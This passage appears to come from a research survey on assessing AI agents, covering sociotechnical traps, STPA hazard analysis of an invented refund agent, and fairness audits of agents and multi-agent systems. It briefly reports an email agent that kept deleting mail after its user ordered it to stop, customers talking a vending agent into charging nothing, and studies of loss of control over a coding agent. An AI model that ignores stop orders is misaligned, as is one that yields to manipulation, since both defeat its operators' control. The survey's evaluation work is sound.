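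A hypothetical agent that handles refunds for an online shop can show how each trap applies today. The agent reads customers' messages and orders, asks for a photograph if goods arrived damaged, pays refunds of up to $100 by itself, and passes larger or disputed claims to staff.

The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system over which a standard such as fairness should hold. Selbst and colleagues' main example is a program that scores defendants before trial. Suppose it recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If the judge always follows it for the first group but overrules a quarter of its release recommendations for the second, the release rates are 60% and 45%. The program's fairness guarantee was correct but covered only the recommendations. An agent that pays refunds itself has no judge to overrule it, which makes this part of the problem simpler.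 But the assessment also has to include the payment system, any fraud score the agent consults, and customers who give up halfway. More autonomy makes the trap more serious because every extra tool adds something that a test of the model leaves out.

The *portability trap* is the reuse of a system in a setting it does not suit. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. Their engineers had not considered how a village might share a generator or pay for its electricity. If a pharmacy copies the refund agent, a photograph of the damaged goods will reveal the customer's illness. This trap, too, grows with autonomy. Moving an older classifier to a new task usually meant at least collecting new data, while moving an agent may take only a new paragraph of instructions. An agent can also drift into a new setting in the middle of a conversation,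 as when a customer who wants a refund for a medicine asks whether it is safe to stop taking it.

Autonomy makes less difference to the *formalism trap*, which is treating fairness as something a formula can capture. Dismissing an employee can be legal or illegal depending on the reason, even when the outcome is the same. Even the four-fifths rule is only the first step of a legal test. The employer may then show that its selection method is related to the job, and the rejected applicant may point to an equally effective method that discriminates less. Comparing refusal rates likewise does not show whether an agent refused a customer for applying too late or under a rule it had made up. The rates would not show the reason for a refusal if a clerk or a conventional program had made the decisions, either.

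The *ripple effect trap* means failing to see how people change once the technology arrives. When two very similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machine and interpret its images. The shop's staff, who used to see every claim, may lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Customers may tell each other which phrases get a refund. Of the five traps, autonomy probably worsens this one the most, because the agent acts on people's new behaviour immediately and on every claim. For example, customers talked the vending agent into charging nothing.

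The *solutionism trap* is failing to ask whether technology is the best solution. If most claims come from badly packed parcels, the shop may need thicker cardboard rather than an agent. The same question applies to agents as to other technology, but it is easier to skip because a company that already pays for a general-purpose agent will be tempted to use it for everything.

Designers cannot include all of society in an assessment, so Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or a person's decision. For the shop, that could mean assessing the agent together with the staff who receive its difficult claims. Even this minimum excludes any assessment that consists only of running test questions through a model.

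### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues turned the sociotechnical view into a scheme for testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They propose three layers:

- *Capability* evaluation tests the technical parts by themselves, including the model's outputs and its training data. The shop could write 500 refund requests and count how often the agent applies the policy correctly.
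- *Human interaction* evaluation studies what happens when people use the system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The shop could watch real customers make claims, and check whether staff read the agent's summaries before approving them.
- *Systemic impact* evaluation looks at effects on institutions, the economy and society, some of which appear only at scale. If most shops used such agents and fraud rose, they might all tighten their refund policies, and honest customers would pay for it.

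Findings from each layer inform the others. Weidinger and colleagues note that differences in how well a system serves different groups can show up in the second layer and warn of unequal effects in the third. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how people disagree when they label data for language models, summarises the first layer as an early indicator of harm that is not sufficient evidence by itself.

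The second layer covers people who interact with the system, so it fits agents a little awkwardly. Agents can also affect people who don't use them, such as the colleagues who received the calendar agent's email and the gym member whom another agent removed from a waiting list. An evaluator who wants to cover these third parties has to add them deliberately.

There is only indirect evidence of how far recent work on agents goes beyond the first layer. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 surveys of the field from 2025. Most covered the evolution, architecture and applications of agents. Some covered ethics or governance, but usually separately from technical design. Because these are surveys of research, they show what researchers pay attention to but not what testers do. Some tests clearly do reach the second layer. Anthropic's vending experiments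 put an agent among real customers, who found weaknesses that a set of written questions might well have missed.

An evaluator can use the three layers to decide what kinds of evidence to collect, but the layers do not specify where in a deployment to look for trouble. Safety engineers have a method for deciding where to look.

### Where STPA comes from

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method for finding hazards, from Leveson's work on accidents. Older methods look for parts that break. Leveson argued that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part works as intended, because nothing keeps the interactions between parts within safe limits. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control, where the controller may be a person, an organisation or a program. Engineers have used it in aviation, nuclear power and space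 flight.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked whether STPA could also help with algorithmic harm. They interviewed 30 people at six companies who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning as part of their work. Each interviewee got an introduction to STPA of about five minutes, with a new surgical technique as the example, and then discussed how it might apply to their own systems. The interviewees liked its structure, and several liked that it begins with the people who could lose something. These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, so they are weak evidence that the method works.

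*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) then tested the method on a program that generates images from text, as a film-maker might use it for storyboards. The analysis followed the standard steps without adapting them to social risks. It found 22 unsafe actions in the preparation of training data, 16 in the combination of several models in one product, and 9 in the film-maker's use of the program. One was that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Another was that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the program could fail to understand artists from those groups.

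In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA and applied it to a warning system for infections in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generation. They recommend using existing harm taxonomies to decide what counts as a loss, and cite the one by Shelby and colleagues. They also treat a component's role as dependent on its context. The infection warning only informs a doctor, who may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital orders doctors to follow it. The insulin program is the closest to an agent because it acts without a human in between, although the researchers say that none of their cases involves agentic AI.

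### STPA for a refund agent

The method has four steps. The example below continues with the invented shop and covers only part of what a full analysis would.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to something that a stakeholder values. The shop's analyst lists four:

- L1: Customers do not get money that the shop owes them.
- L2: The shop pays claims that it does not owe.
- L3: Blind customers get refunds less often, or with more effort, than sighted customers with equally good claims.
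- L4: A customer's private information reaches somebody else.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Four hazards follow from these losses:

- H1: A valid claim stays unpaid and no person is looking at it (L1, L3).
- H2: A payment can go out before anyone has checked the claim (L2).
- H3: The only route to a refund requires something that some customers cannot do (L1, L3).
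- H4: Details of one customer's order are in a conversation about another's (L4).

The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. This table shows the control structure for the shop.

| Controller | Control actions | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds manager | Sets the refund policy; sets the $100 limit; chooses the agent's tools | Agent and staff | Weekly totals of refunds, refusals and complaints |
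| Support staff | Approve a claim; refuse a claim; take over a conversation | Agent and claim | The agent's summary of the claim |
| Agent | Asks for evidence; pays; refuses; passes the claim to staff | Claim | The customer's replies; confirmation from the payment system |

The last column shows a problem. The manager's weekly totals leave out a customer who gives up when the agent asks for a photograph, because she has received neither a refund nor a refusal and may not complain either.

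**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways in which each control action could create a hazard. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the four from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, and they form the rows of the next table.

| How the action is unsafe | The agent pays a refund | The agent passes a claim to staff |
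|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | The agent leaves a valid claim unpaid (H1) | The agent keeps asking a blind customer for a photograph (H1, H3) |
| It happens and causes a hazard | The agent pays somebody who has taken over a customer's account (H2) | The agent attaches another customer's order (H4) |
| It happens too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the returned parcel (H2) | The agent waits until the deadline for refunds has passed (H1) |
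| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent repeats a payment because the confirmation is slow (H2) | The agent takes the conversation back before anyone on the staff has replied (H1) |

The fourth row suits continuous actions such as braking better than brief ones such as a payment. Working through it still helped identify the repeated payment, which someone considering only whether decisions are right or wrong could easily overlook.

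**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen, and why a correct action might have no effect. There are several possible reasons why nobody on the staff ever deals with the blind customer's claim:

- The agent's instructions require a photograph and mention no exceptions, so it treats her explanation as missing evidence.
- The manager wants fewer than 5% of claims to reach staff, so the shop has set the agent to try again before it asks for help.
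- The software closes a claim after seven days of silence and records that the customer withdrew it, so the manager never learns of the problem.
- The agent does pass the claim on, but nobody reads the queue at weekends and the software closes it first.

Only the first of these is about the agent's instructions. The second is a management target, the third is an ordinary line of code, and the fourth is a staffing problem. Buying a better model would fix none of them. The analyst can turn each into a requirement, for example that the agent offer an alternative to a photograph, or that the weekly report include abandoned claims.

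The boundary of an assessment can determine whether it finds a disparity. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 sighted and 100 blind customers for a photograph, and their claims are equally good. Of these, 900 sighted customers and 50 blind customers send one. The agent then pays 90% of the completed claims in each group, so a test of its decisions finds no difference. But of all the customers asked, 81% of the sighted (810) and only 45% of the blind (45) get their money. The ratio between the two rates is 0.56, well below four-fifths. The shop probably does not know which customers are blind, so it may have to read a sample of abandoned claims instead of comparing rates.

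### What the method adds to a harm taxonomy

The taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues would give a team good reason to consider blind customers under quality-of-service harm, but it would not have led the team to the seven-day rule. STPA leads to the rule, but only because somebody listed L3 as a loss. An analyst who considered only fraud and overpayment could follow every step of STPA correctly and never find the problem. The two tools are therefore complementary, much as Rismani and colleagues propose.

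Their infection warning is a real example of this. An audit of the model could find acceptable accuracy, yet a baby could still be harmed because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one. Tracing the causes back through the control structure shows whether to change the training data, the model or the doctor's instructions.

The method also fits the case of the OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email after its user told it to stop. An analyst who had drawn an arrow from the user to the agent would have had to ask what happens if an order to stop arrives late or has no effect. This is hindsight, though, and does not prove that an analyst would have caught the problem beforehand.

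For agents, the best test so far is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company might use a coding agent internally, and analysed it with STPA and two related methods. Using STPA, they identified a risk that a person would correctly decide to shut an agent down, but too late to prevent damage, because the internal procedure was slow or the warning was waiting in a queue. Tests of the model would not reveal this risk.

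STPA is also less suited to losses of safety in which everybody acts more or less acceptably, because it starts from control actions that go wrong. A related method, the *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM), follows how ordinary variation in people's work spreads through an organisation, and it partly covered this gap. It drew attention to reviewers, even careful ones, who read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code and then tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

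None of these studies shows that STPA prevents harm. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that their hazards occur in any real company, and they declined to rank them because there is no public data on how often things go wrong. Rismani and colleagues checked their image-generation results against published research, which is a reasonable way to recognise known problems but cannot validate new ones. A fair comparison would give one team STPA and another a taxonomy, then test which team better predicted the same agent's failures.

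### The cost of an analysis

In the image-generation study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of one part of the system, excluding preparation. The preparation included eight expert interviews and three 90-minute workshops with artists. For the insulin program, the preparation included monthly meetings over eight months.

The work also grows quickly with the number of control actions. Each can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action can have four types of cause, so

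number of scenarios = control actions × 4 × 4.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. The refund example has ten control actions, so a single shop could have up to 160 scenarios. Someone has to review them all to find the irrelevant ones.

This work is also hard for organisations to take on. One product manager told Rismani and colleagues that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do it. Others said product teams want to launch on time and may see an assessment as a delay. A small shop that rents its agent is even less likely to employ a safety engineer.

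Language models may reduce this effort. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked effectively through the checklist of unsafe actions for a system in which other language models call outside software. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) regard the effort STPA takes, not its value, as the obstacle to its use. Their tool drafted between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. They also warn that language models cite safety standards that do not exist and write requirements too vague to test. In two earlier studies summarised by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, about half of such output or less was correct. Drafting therefore takes less work than before, but an expert still has to check a long list in which many entries may be wrong.

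The agent's provider might sensibly analyse a typical deployment once, leaving each shop to examine only what it does differently. The provider could find the seven-day rule, while the shop would know that nobody reads the queue at weekends. This risks the portability trap, since a shop may not notice which of its differences matter, but it is more realistic than expecting every deployer to do the whole analysis itself.

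### When nobody can list the actions

STPA requires a list of control actions, and an agent may be able to do more than anyone can list. This is less of a problem if the agent's tools are fixed, because an analyst can treat each tool as a control action. For an agent with ten tools, the analyst would examine ten control actions and 40 ways for them to be unsafe, four for each, however many paths the agent could take. The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend would supply the list.

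Such a list can miss risks in the calendar agent, because whether sending an email is safe depends on what the agent has already read. STPA allows for this by describing the context of each unsafe action, but somebody still has to think of the right context. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn the results of the analysis into strict rules. For example, an email must not contain details that are private to people other than the recipient. They then used a program to check every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The guarantee holds for the given tools and depends on private data being labeled correctly.

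They chose a narrow agent because they considered general-purpose agents too broad for anyone to state precise safety requirements. Some of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about systems with no defined use. For image generation, Rismani and colleagues dealt with this by analysing one use, making and sharing a storyboard, instead of everything people might do with the program. That works for a company that knows what it wants its agent for, but it gives the provider of a general-purpose agent only a sample of uses.

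The method works least well for an agent that can write and run any code. "Runs code" is a single entry on the list, but it covers almost everything a computer can do, so the four questions about it have no useful answers. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent of roughly this kind, and they got results by keeping the analysis at a high level and examining the people around the agent, including who can stop it and how soon they would know to do so. People's control actions are still few enough to list, even when the agent's are not. This kind of analysis can show that nobody could stop the agent in time, but not what the agent might do before it is stopped, and an organisation that needs to know that has to give the agent fewer tools.

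## Whether fairness tests of answers predict how agents treat people

The shop's refund agent paid the same share of completed claims from blind and sighted customers, so a test of its decisions would have missed the problem. Many fairness tests of language models grade what the model writes rather than its decisions, on the assumption that a model that avoids stereotypes in its answers will also treat people fairly when it acts.

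### Tests that grade text

BBQ, one of the best-known fairness tests, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. A question might describe a grandfather and grandson outside a shop and ask which of them couldn't use a phone app. If the text doesn't settle it, the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the grandfather gets a worse score. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs similarly check whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to alternatives. All three test for representational harm, but an agent that screens applicants can also cause allocative harm.

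A fairness score can predict behaviour only if it is reasonably stable, and these scores often aren't. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave BBQ and another benchmark to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the questions the same but tried 22 combinations of answer-option format and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. In the median case, these choices explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's score, depending on the measure. Some scores changed sign, making the same model appear biased in opposite directions, and models moved from one end of the rankings to the other. Results also depend on the kind of task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini would get opposite verdicts on the same groups from a decision-making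 task and a sentence-completion task.

Li, Shirado and Das compared answers with decisions more directly in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025). In one case, they told GPT-4o that somebody had evacuated before a flood and asked for the person's most likely gender. They found significant bias in 1 of 12 such cases. Then they had the model invent characters of different genders, ethnicities and political views, and decide as each character would. The decisions differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 12 cases.

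This striking gap is a good reason not to rely on a model's answers, but it does not measure discrimination, because the characters were making choices about their own lives. A model that portrays women as leaving a flood zone more readily than men may still treat male and female applicants alike.

### Audits that change only a name

Economists use a more direct method, sending employers invented résumés under different names. When Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in a study published in 2004, white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. They assigned the names at random, so the difference had to come from the names. In a *counterfactual name audit* of a language model, the tester similarly submits one application under several names and compares the decisions.

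These audits are closer to what an agent does, but their results conflict. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the reverse, and two had mixed results, sometimes for the same model.

Lukk suspected that the format of the audit was responsible, and tested 14 models on 600 invented appeals for money. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked appeals side by side. The racial gap was also smaller when the test was obvious. When the models divided $10,000 among several appeals that differed only in the names, they mostly split it equally, and the gap was $36. When each appeal also told a different story, the gap rose to $121. These are small sums, but an agent at work will mostly see cases that differ in more than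 the names.

Even a good audit of a model's scores may not predict who gets selected. Suppose a model gives four applicants from one group scores of 90, 90, 90 and 30, and gives four from another group 75 each. Both groups average 75, but if there are three interviews, the first group gets all of them. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, compared bias measures with selection outcomes for ten models, all now old. In résumé screening, the gap in average scores had almost no correlation with the gap in who was selected (0.13). A measure based on how often the model ranked a member of one group above a member of the other had a much stronger correlation (0.86). An auditor therefore has to know how the scores will be used, including whether the agent itself may act on them in its next step.

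### Flip rate and spread

Two measures are common in name audits. The *counterfactual flip rate* compares two names:

flip rate = profiles whose decision changes with the name / all profiles.

The *group score spread* uses all the names. For each profile, the auditor subtracts the lowest score from the highest, then averages these differences across the profiles.

In this invented example, a model scores four applicants under three names and advances anyone with at least 60 points.

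| Profile | Name A | Name B | Name C | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 79 | 84 | 5 |
| 2 | 61 | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| 3 | 59 | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| 4 | 34 | 35 | 30 | 5 |

Switching from name A to name B changes the decision for profiles 2 and 3, so the flip rate is 2/4, or 50%. The spread is 5 points. Each name advances half the time, so the four-fifths rule would not indicate adverse impact, and the average scores are almost identical at 59, 58.5 and 58.5. The name seems to affect individual applicants without consistently disadvantaging any group.

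Profile 2 might have received 61 and then 58 even under a single name, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. An auditor has to submit identical applications repeatedly to find out how much of the difference in scores is random variation.

### AgentFairBench and its correction

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures to test whether language models discriminate when they act. It takes the measures from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a study of software that grades call-centre staff.

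They wrote artificial profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, with no demographic details. Each profile appeared under six names, which people tend to read as white, Black or Hispanic and as male or female. For every profile the model gave a decision (advance the applicant, approve the loan, escalate the patient) and a score. There were five conditions:

- The model decides directly.
- It decides directly, but the prompt has extra wording to make it as long as the next one.
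- It reasons step by step first.
- It imagines a debate between an advocate and a sceptic.
- It may request one more piece of information.

The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. They tested Haiku and Llama in all three domains, but they report results for Sonnet and Fable only for the direct and debate conditions in hiring.

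In an early draft, the team found that the spread across six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. This was almost entirely a statistical mistake, because the gap between the highest and lowest values tends to grow with the number of draws. Two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by about 4.1.

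For noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected values are

difference between two runs = 1.128σ

range over six groups = 2.534σ

and 2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25. With no discrimination at all, the six-group range is therefore still about two and a quarter times the two-run difference. The correction is to compare six scores with six scores. Morla and colleagues used repeated calls to estimate how widely six scores would spread through noise alone, and divided the observed spread by that. A ratio of 1 means that the names add nothing visible. Before the correction, 32 of 40 combinations of model, domain and condition were above 1, and afterwards only 10 were.

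The correction is useful beyond this benchmark, because any audit that compares many groups against a two-run difference will have the same error. It is a mathematical result, so it does not depend on which models the team tested.

### The results

The spread cannot show whether the same group keeps losing, as the table of four applicants illustrates, so Morla and colleagues added another test. If names don't affect the scores, shuffling each profile's six scores among the six groups should make little difference. They did this 10,000 times and counted how often the groups' average scores were at least as far apart as in the original data.

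The two methods disagreed. In the main analysis, two of the 34 combinations had spreads clearly wider than noise, one in hiring and one in lending, both from Llama. Neither showed a consistent ordering of the groups. Their spread-to-noise ratios are also uncertain because Llama's answers barely varied between some runs, which makes the noise estimate unreliable.

Four other combinations, all in hiring, showed differences between groups that were unlikely to be due to chance. Two came from Sonnet, one from Fable and one from Llama. The gaps between the highest and lowest group averages were small, at 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In all four, applications with names that people read as white and male scored lowest on average, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. One of the four also failed the four-fifths rule. Sonnet, deciding directly, advanced 50% of applications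 with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.77.

The direction was the same when the team added twelve new hiring profiles, though the evidence for this is modest. Haiku was an exception. It gave the lowest scores to Black male names, and the gap of 4.5 points was the largest in the study but just short of significance. Each group had only five names, and names also suggest class and, for the Hispanic ones, foreign birth, so the differences cannot be attributed to race alone.

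AgentFairBench shows a model one application at a time, and Lukk's models also favoured minorities in that format. But a recruitment agent usually has to rank applicants against each other, and Lukk's findings suggest that the direction of the bias could then reverse.

No difference between groups remained in lending or triage. With three calls for each name, the test of Haiku's lending decisions had a 92% chance of detecting a large effect but only about an even chance of detecting a moderate one. The triage results are even weaker evidence, because a clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that a yes-or-no decision did not suit triage, which assigns priorities and does not turn patients away.

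Morla and colleagues expected disparities to grow as they moved from direct decisions to more agent-like conditions, but found no such growth. However, every condition was a single model call. The same model wrote both the advocate's and the sceptic's parts, requests for more information went unanswered, and no tools ran. Despite its title, the study is a careful audit of decisions under different instructions, not a test of complete agents.

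In a hiring experiment, Gao and Jiang (*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, 2026) had GPT-5.5 screen invented applications in a single call, and then through an exchange between an agent for the employer and an agent for the candidate. They adjusted the single call's pass mark so that both procedures passed similar numbers of borderline applications. Over three runs, 43 applications passed every time in the single call and 36 did in the exchange, but only 24 passed every time in both. Gao and Jiang did not compare demographic groups, so the exchange may be no less fair. But an audit of the single call would have covered a rather different set of successful applicants from those who passed the exchange.

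### An agent whose tools really run

Medical imaging offers one of the few fairness studies of an agent with working tools. Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, examined an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays by calling on programs that classify images, outline organs or write reports. They looked for unequal treatment in three places:

- Tools: the agent may be less accurate for one group whenever it uses a particular program.
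- Routes: it may send one group's images through a different sequence of programs.
- Reasoning: it may write better or more hesitant explanations for one group.

Overall accuracy typically differed by two or three percentage points between men and women or between younger and older patients. But among cases where the agent used the program that outlines organs, the gap reached 50 points for one group comparison. For men and older patients in some of the data, the agent also went back more often to the program that locates findings in the image. These differences were not predictable from the final answers.

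The evidence is weaker than the size of that gap suggests. An absolute gap is never below zero, so some gap will appear by chance, and many of the confidence intervals for overall accuracy start close to zero. A gap of 50 points may also come from a small number of cases. More importantly, the men and women were different patients with different X-rays, and some may have been harder to diagnose, so this was not a counterfactual audit. The three places to look seem more valuable than the numbers, because an auditor could use them on any agent that records its tool calls.

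### Groups of models

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a group of models is about as fair as its members, which an organisation might assume after testing each model separately. In 20 groups of three, models discussed whether a person earned more than $50,000 or was a good credit risk, stopping when they agreed or after five rounds. Bias here means the difference in accuracy between predictions about men and predictions about women.

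In one group, the members' separate bias scores were 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115, but together they scored 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how the discussion worked. Another group was less biased than any of its members. For most measures, the typical group was slightly less biased than a single model, but a few groups were far more biased, by up to a factor of ten.

The central finding is probably right that the members' scores do not predict the group's, but the examples are less dramatic than they look. The income test covered 488 people, so a rise from 0.115 to 0.133 could come from a few changed decisions. The tenfold increase was in one measure, the gap in precision (how often a "yes" is correct), and such ratios become very large when a single model's gap is close to zero.

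Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents predict which students would fail a course and gave some agents secret instructions to favour girls or boys in borderline cases. They measured the effect as the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate plus the rise in the other group's. If an instruction to favour girls cuts their rate from 30% to 20% and raises the boys' from 30% to 35%, the effect is 0.15.

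In one system, an agent explained patterns in the data, another made predictions, and a third settled disagreements with a conventional statistical model. This table covers instructions that favoured girls in mathematics, and compares the effect of biasing all three agents together with the sum of the effects of biasing each one separately.

| Model | Sum of separate effects | All three biased |
|---|---|---|
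| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that groups of agents amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts. Their figures support this strongly for Gemini 3 and weakly for GPT-5.4, but show the opposite for the other three models. The evidence that groups can suppress bias is more consistent. When only the predicting agent was biased, adding the statistical model and the agent that settled disagreements cut the effect by an average of 74%, because the statistical model's prediction stood whenever the two predictions agreed.

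How the agents are connected also matters. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) replaced some agents' answers with openly sexist ones in networks of five agents. Bias spread most when each agent passed its answer to the next in a chain, and least when most or all of the agents could see each other's answers. In a network with one central agent, biasing that agent did far more damage than biasing up to three of the others.

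They also found that a fairness score can stay almost the same while decisions change. For one model in a chain, the sexist answer altered up to 20% of final decisions, but the gap in equal opportunity hardly changed because the changes largely cancelled out. With another model, some agents explicitly rejected the sexist argument, so they could easily have passed a test that graded their text, but they still changed their decision because they now gave little weight to a woman's education and investment income.

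### What transfers to agents

The counterfactual method transfers best because it requires only two cases that differ in one respect, and the tester doesn't need a theory of how the agent works. It is harder to carry out on agents, because an agent with web search may look up the name on an application and find a different person for each version. The tester would then be comparing search results as well as names. An audit therefore needs a controlled copy of the websites and databases the agent uses.

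The fairness definitions also apply to agents, provided there is an outcome to compare. Selection rates mean the same thing whether a clerk, a program or an agent made the selection. Measuring equal opportunity still requires knowing who was qualified, which is no easier to determine with an agent.

Scoring the text of a model's answers is the part of older fairness testing that transfers least to agents. Text scores are unstable and seem to be a poor guide to decisions, and a decision may be only part of how an agent affects someone. An applicant can lose out because the agent asked her for another certificate, offered her an inconvenient interview or never followed up on a bounced email. The taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues already covers this sort of extra effort in its quality-of-service class, so the gap is more in the tests than in the theory. AgentFairBench began to address it by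 recording which applicants a model requested more information about, and found no significant differences.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether a model's answers predict how an agent built on it treats people over a whole task. Morla and colleagues plan to add working tools and longer tasks in a later version. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) also has models play characters who make choices, and it leaves deployed agents to future work.

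*PersonaCUABench* (2026) comes closer. Its agents operate computers for users with different backgrounds, searching live websites and acting on replicas of real sites. But it covers the people an agent works for, not those it makes decisions about. The users are also simulated by language models, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) considers unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of agents.

The missing experiment could use a recruitment agent with a copy of an applicant database, a calendar, an email account and a closed set of web pages. The agent would handle the whole process, from reading applications and asking for missing documents to ranking applicants, booking interviews and sending rejections. The testers would rotate names among realistic applications that differed enough not to look like copies, and applicants would reply to the agent's emails from a fixed script. For each name,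 the testers would record whether the applicant got an interview, how many requests they had to answer and how long they waited.

Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles and three repetitions to detect a moderate effect. With six names, that makes 648 applications per model. This is affordable if the agent handles them in batches, but applicants in the same batch compete with each other, and the analysis would have to allow for that. The testers would also give each model a text benchmark and a single-call name audit. With ten or more models, they could check whether those that did well on these two tests also treated applicants most equally when acting as agents. If the single-call audit predicted this well, most organisations could keep using it and run the full experiment only for agents that make serious decisions.

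## Whether assessment can capture harm that builds up over many actions

Even an experiment that followed a recruitment agent through a whole round of hiring would miss some harms, because they appear only over a longer period or across several employers. Each action may be too small to count as harmful by itself. Small actions can add up in three ways:

- **One agent works on a long task.** An agent moving a company's files gets temporary access to the payroll folder early on, and hours later it finishes without giving the access back.
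- **One agent deals with the same people for months.** A shopping assistant that keeps suggesting the same supermarket may eventually change where its user likes to shop.
- **Many copies of one model act at once.** If most landlords use agents built on the same model, a tenant whom one agent turns down may find that they all do.

Researchers had models of slow and combined harms well before there were agents, mostly for lending, recommendations and hiring.

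### A fair lending rule that lowers credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness rules do to people after the decision. In their main example, a bank lends on the basis of credit scores. A borrower who repays gains points and one who defaults loses them, so for anyone who gets a loan

expected change in score = P(repays) × gain + P(defaults) × loss.

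In the model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan improves the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank makes money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that cares only about profit will then avoid the loans that lower people's expected scores.

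Suppose the bank has to lend to the same share of people in each of two groups. In this invented example, the larger group has five times as many people, and 80% of them have a 90% chance of repaying. Turning those customers away would cost the bank too much, so it raises the smaller group's lending rate to 80%. The table shows the effect on 100 people in the smaller group.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | People | Loans without the rule | Loans with equal rates |
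|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | −15 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 40% | −60 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Average change over all 100 people | | | +10.5 | −12 |

A test of selection rates shows no disparity, because 80% of each group get a loan. But the smaller group's average score falls by 12 points, and its members will find it harder to get their next loan.

Liu and colleagues found the same effect using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, equal lending rates across racial groups lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much as that profit, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone and the average did not fall. Equality of opportunity, which equalizes lending rates only among people who would repay, did not lower the average in these data, although in theory it can.

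The risk is also smaller if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people who can afford them. This is therefore a good argument against judging fairness rules by a single day's decisions, though a weak one against the rules in general.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. Machine learning usually looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model, so they define

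performative risk = the model's average error on the population that results from using it.

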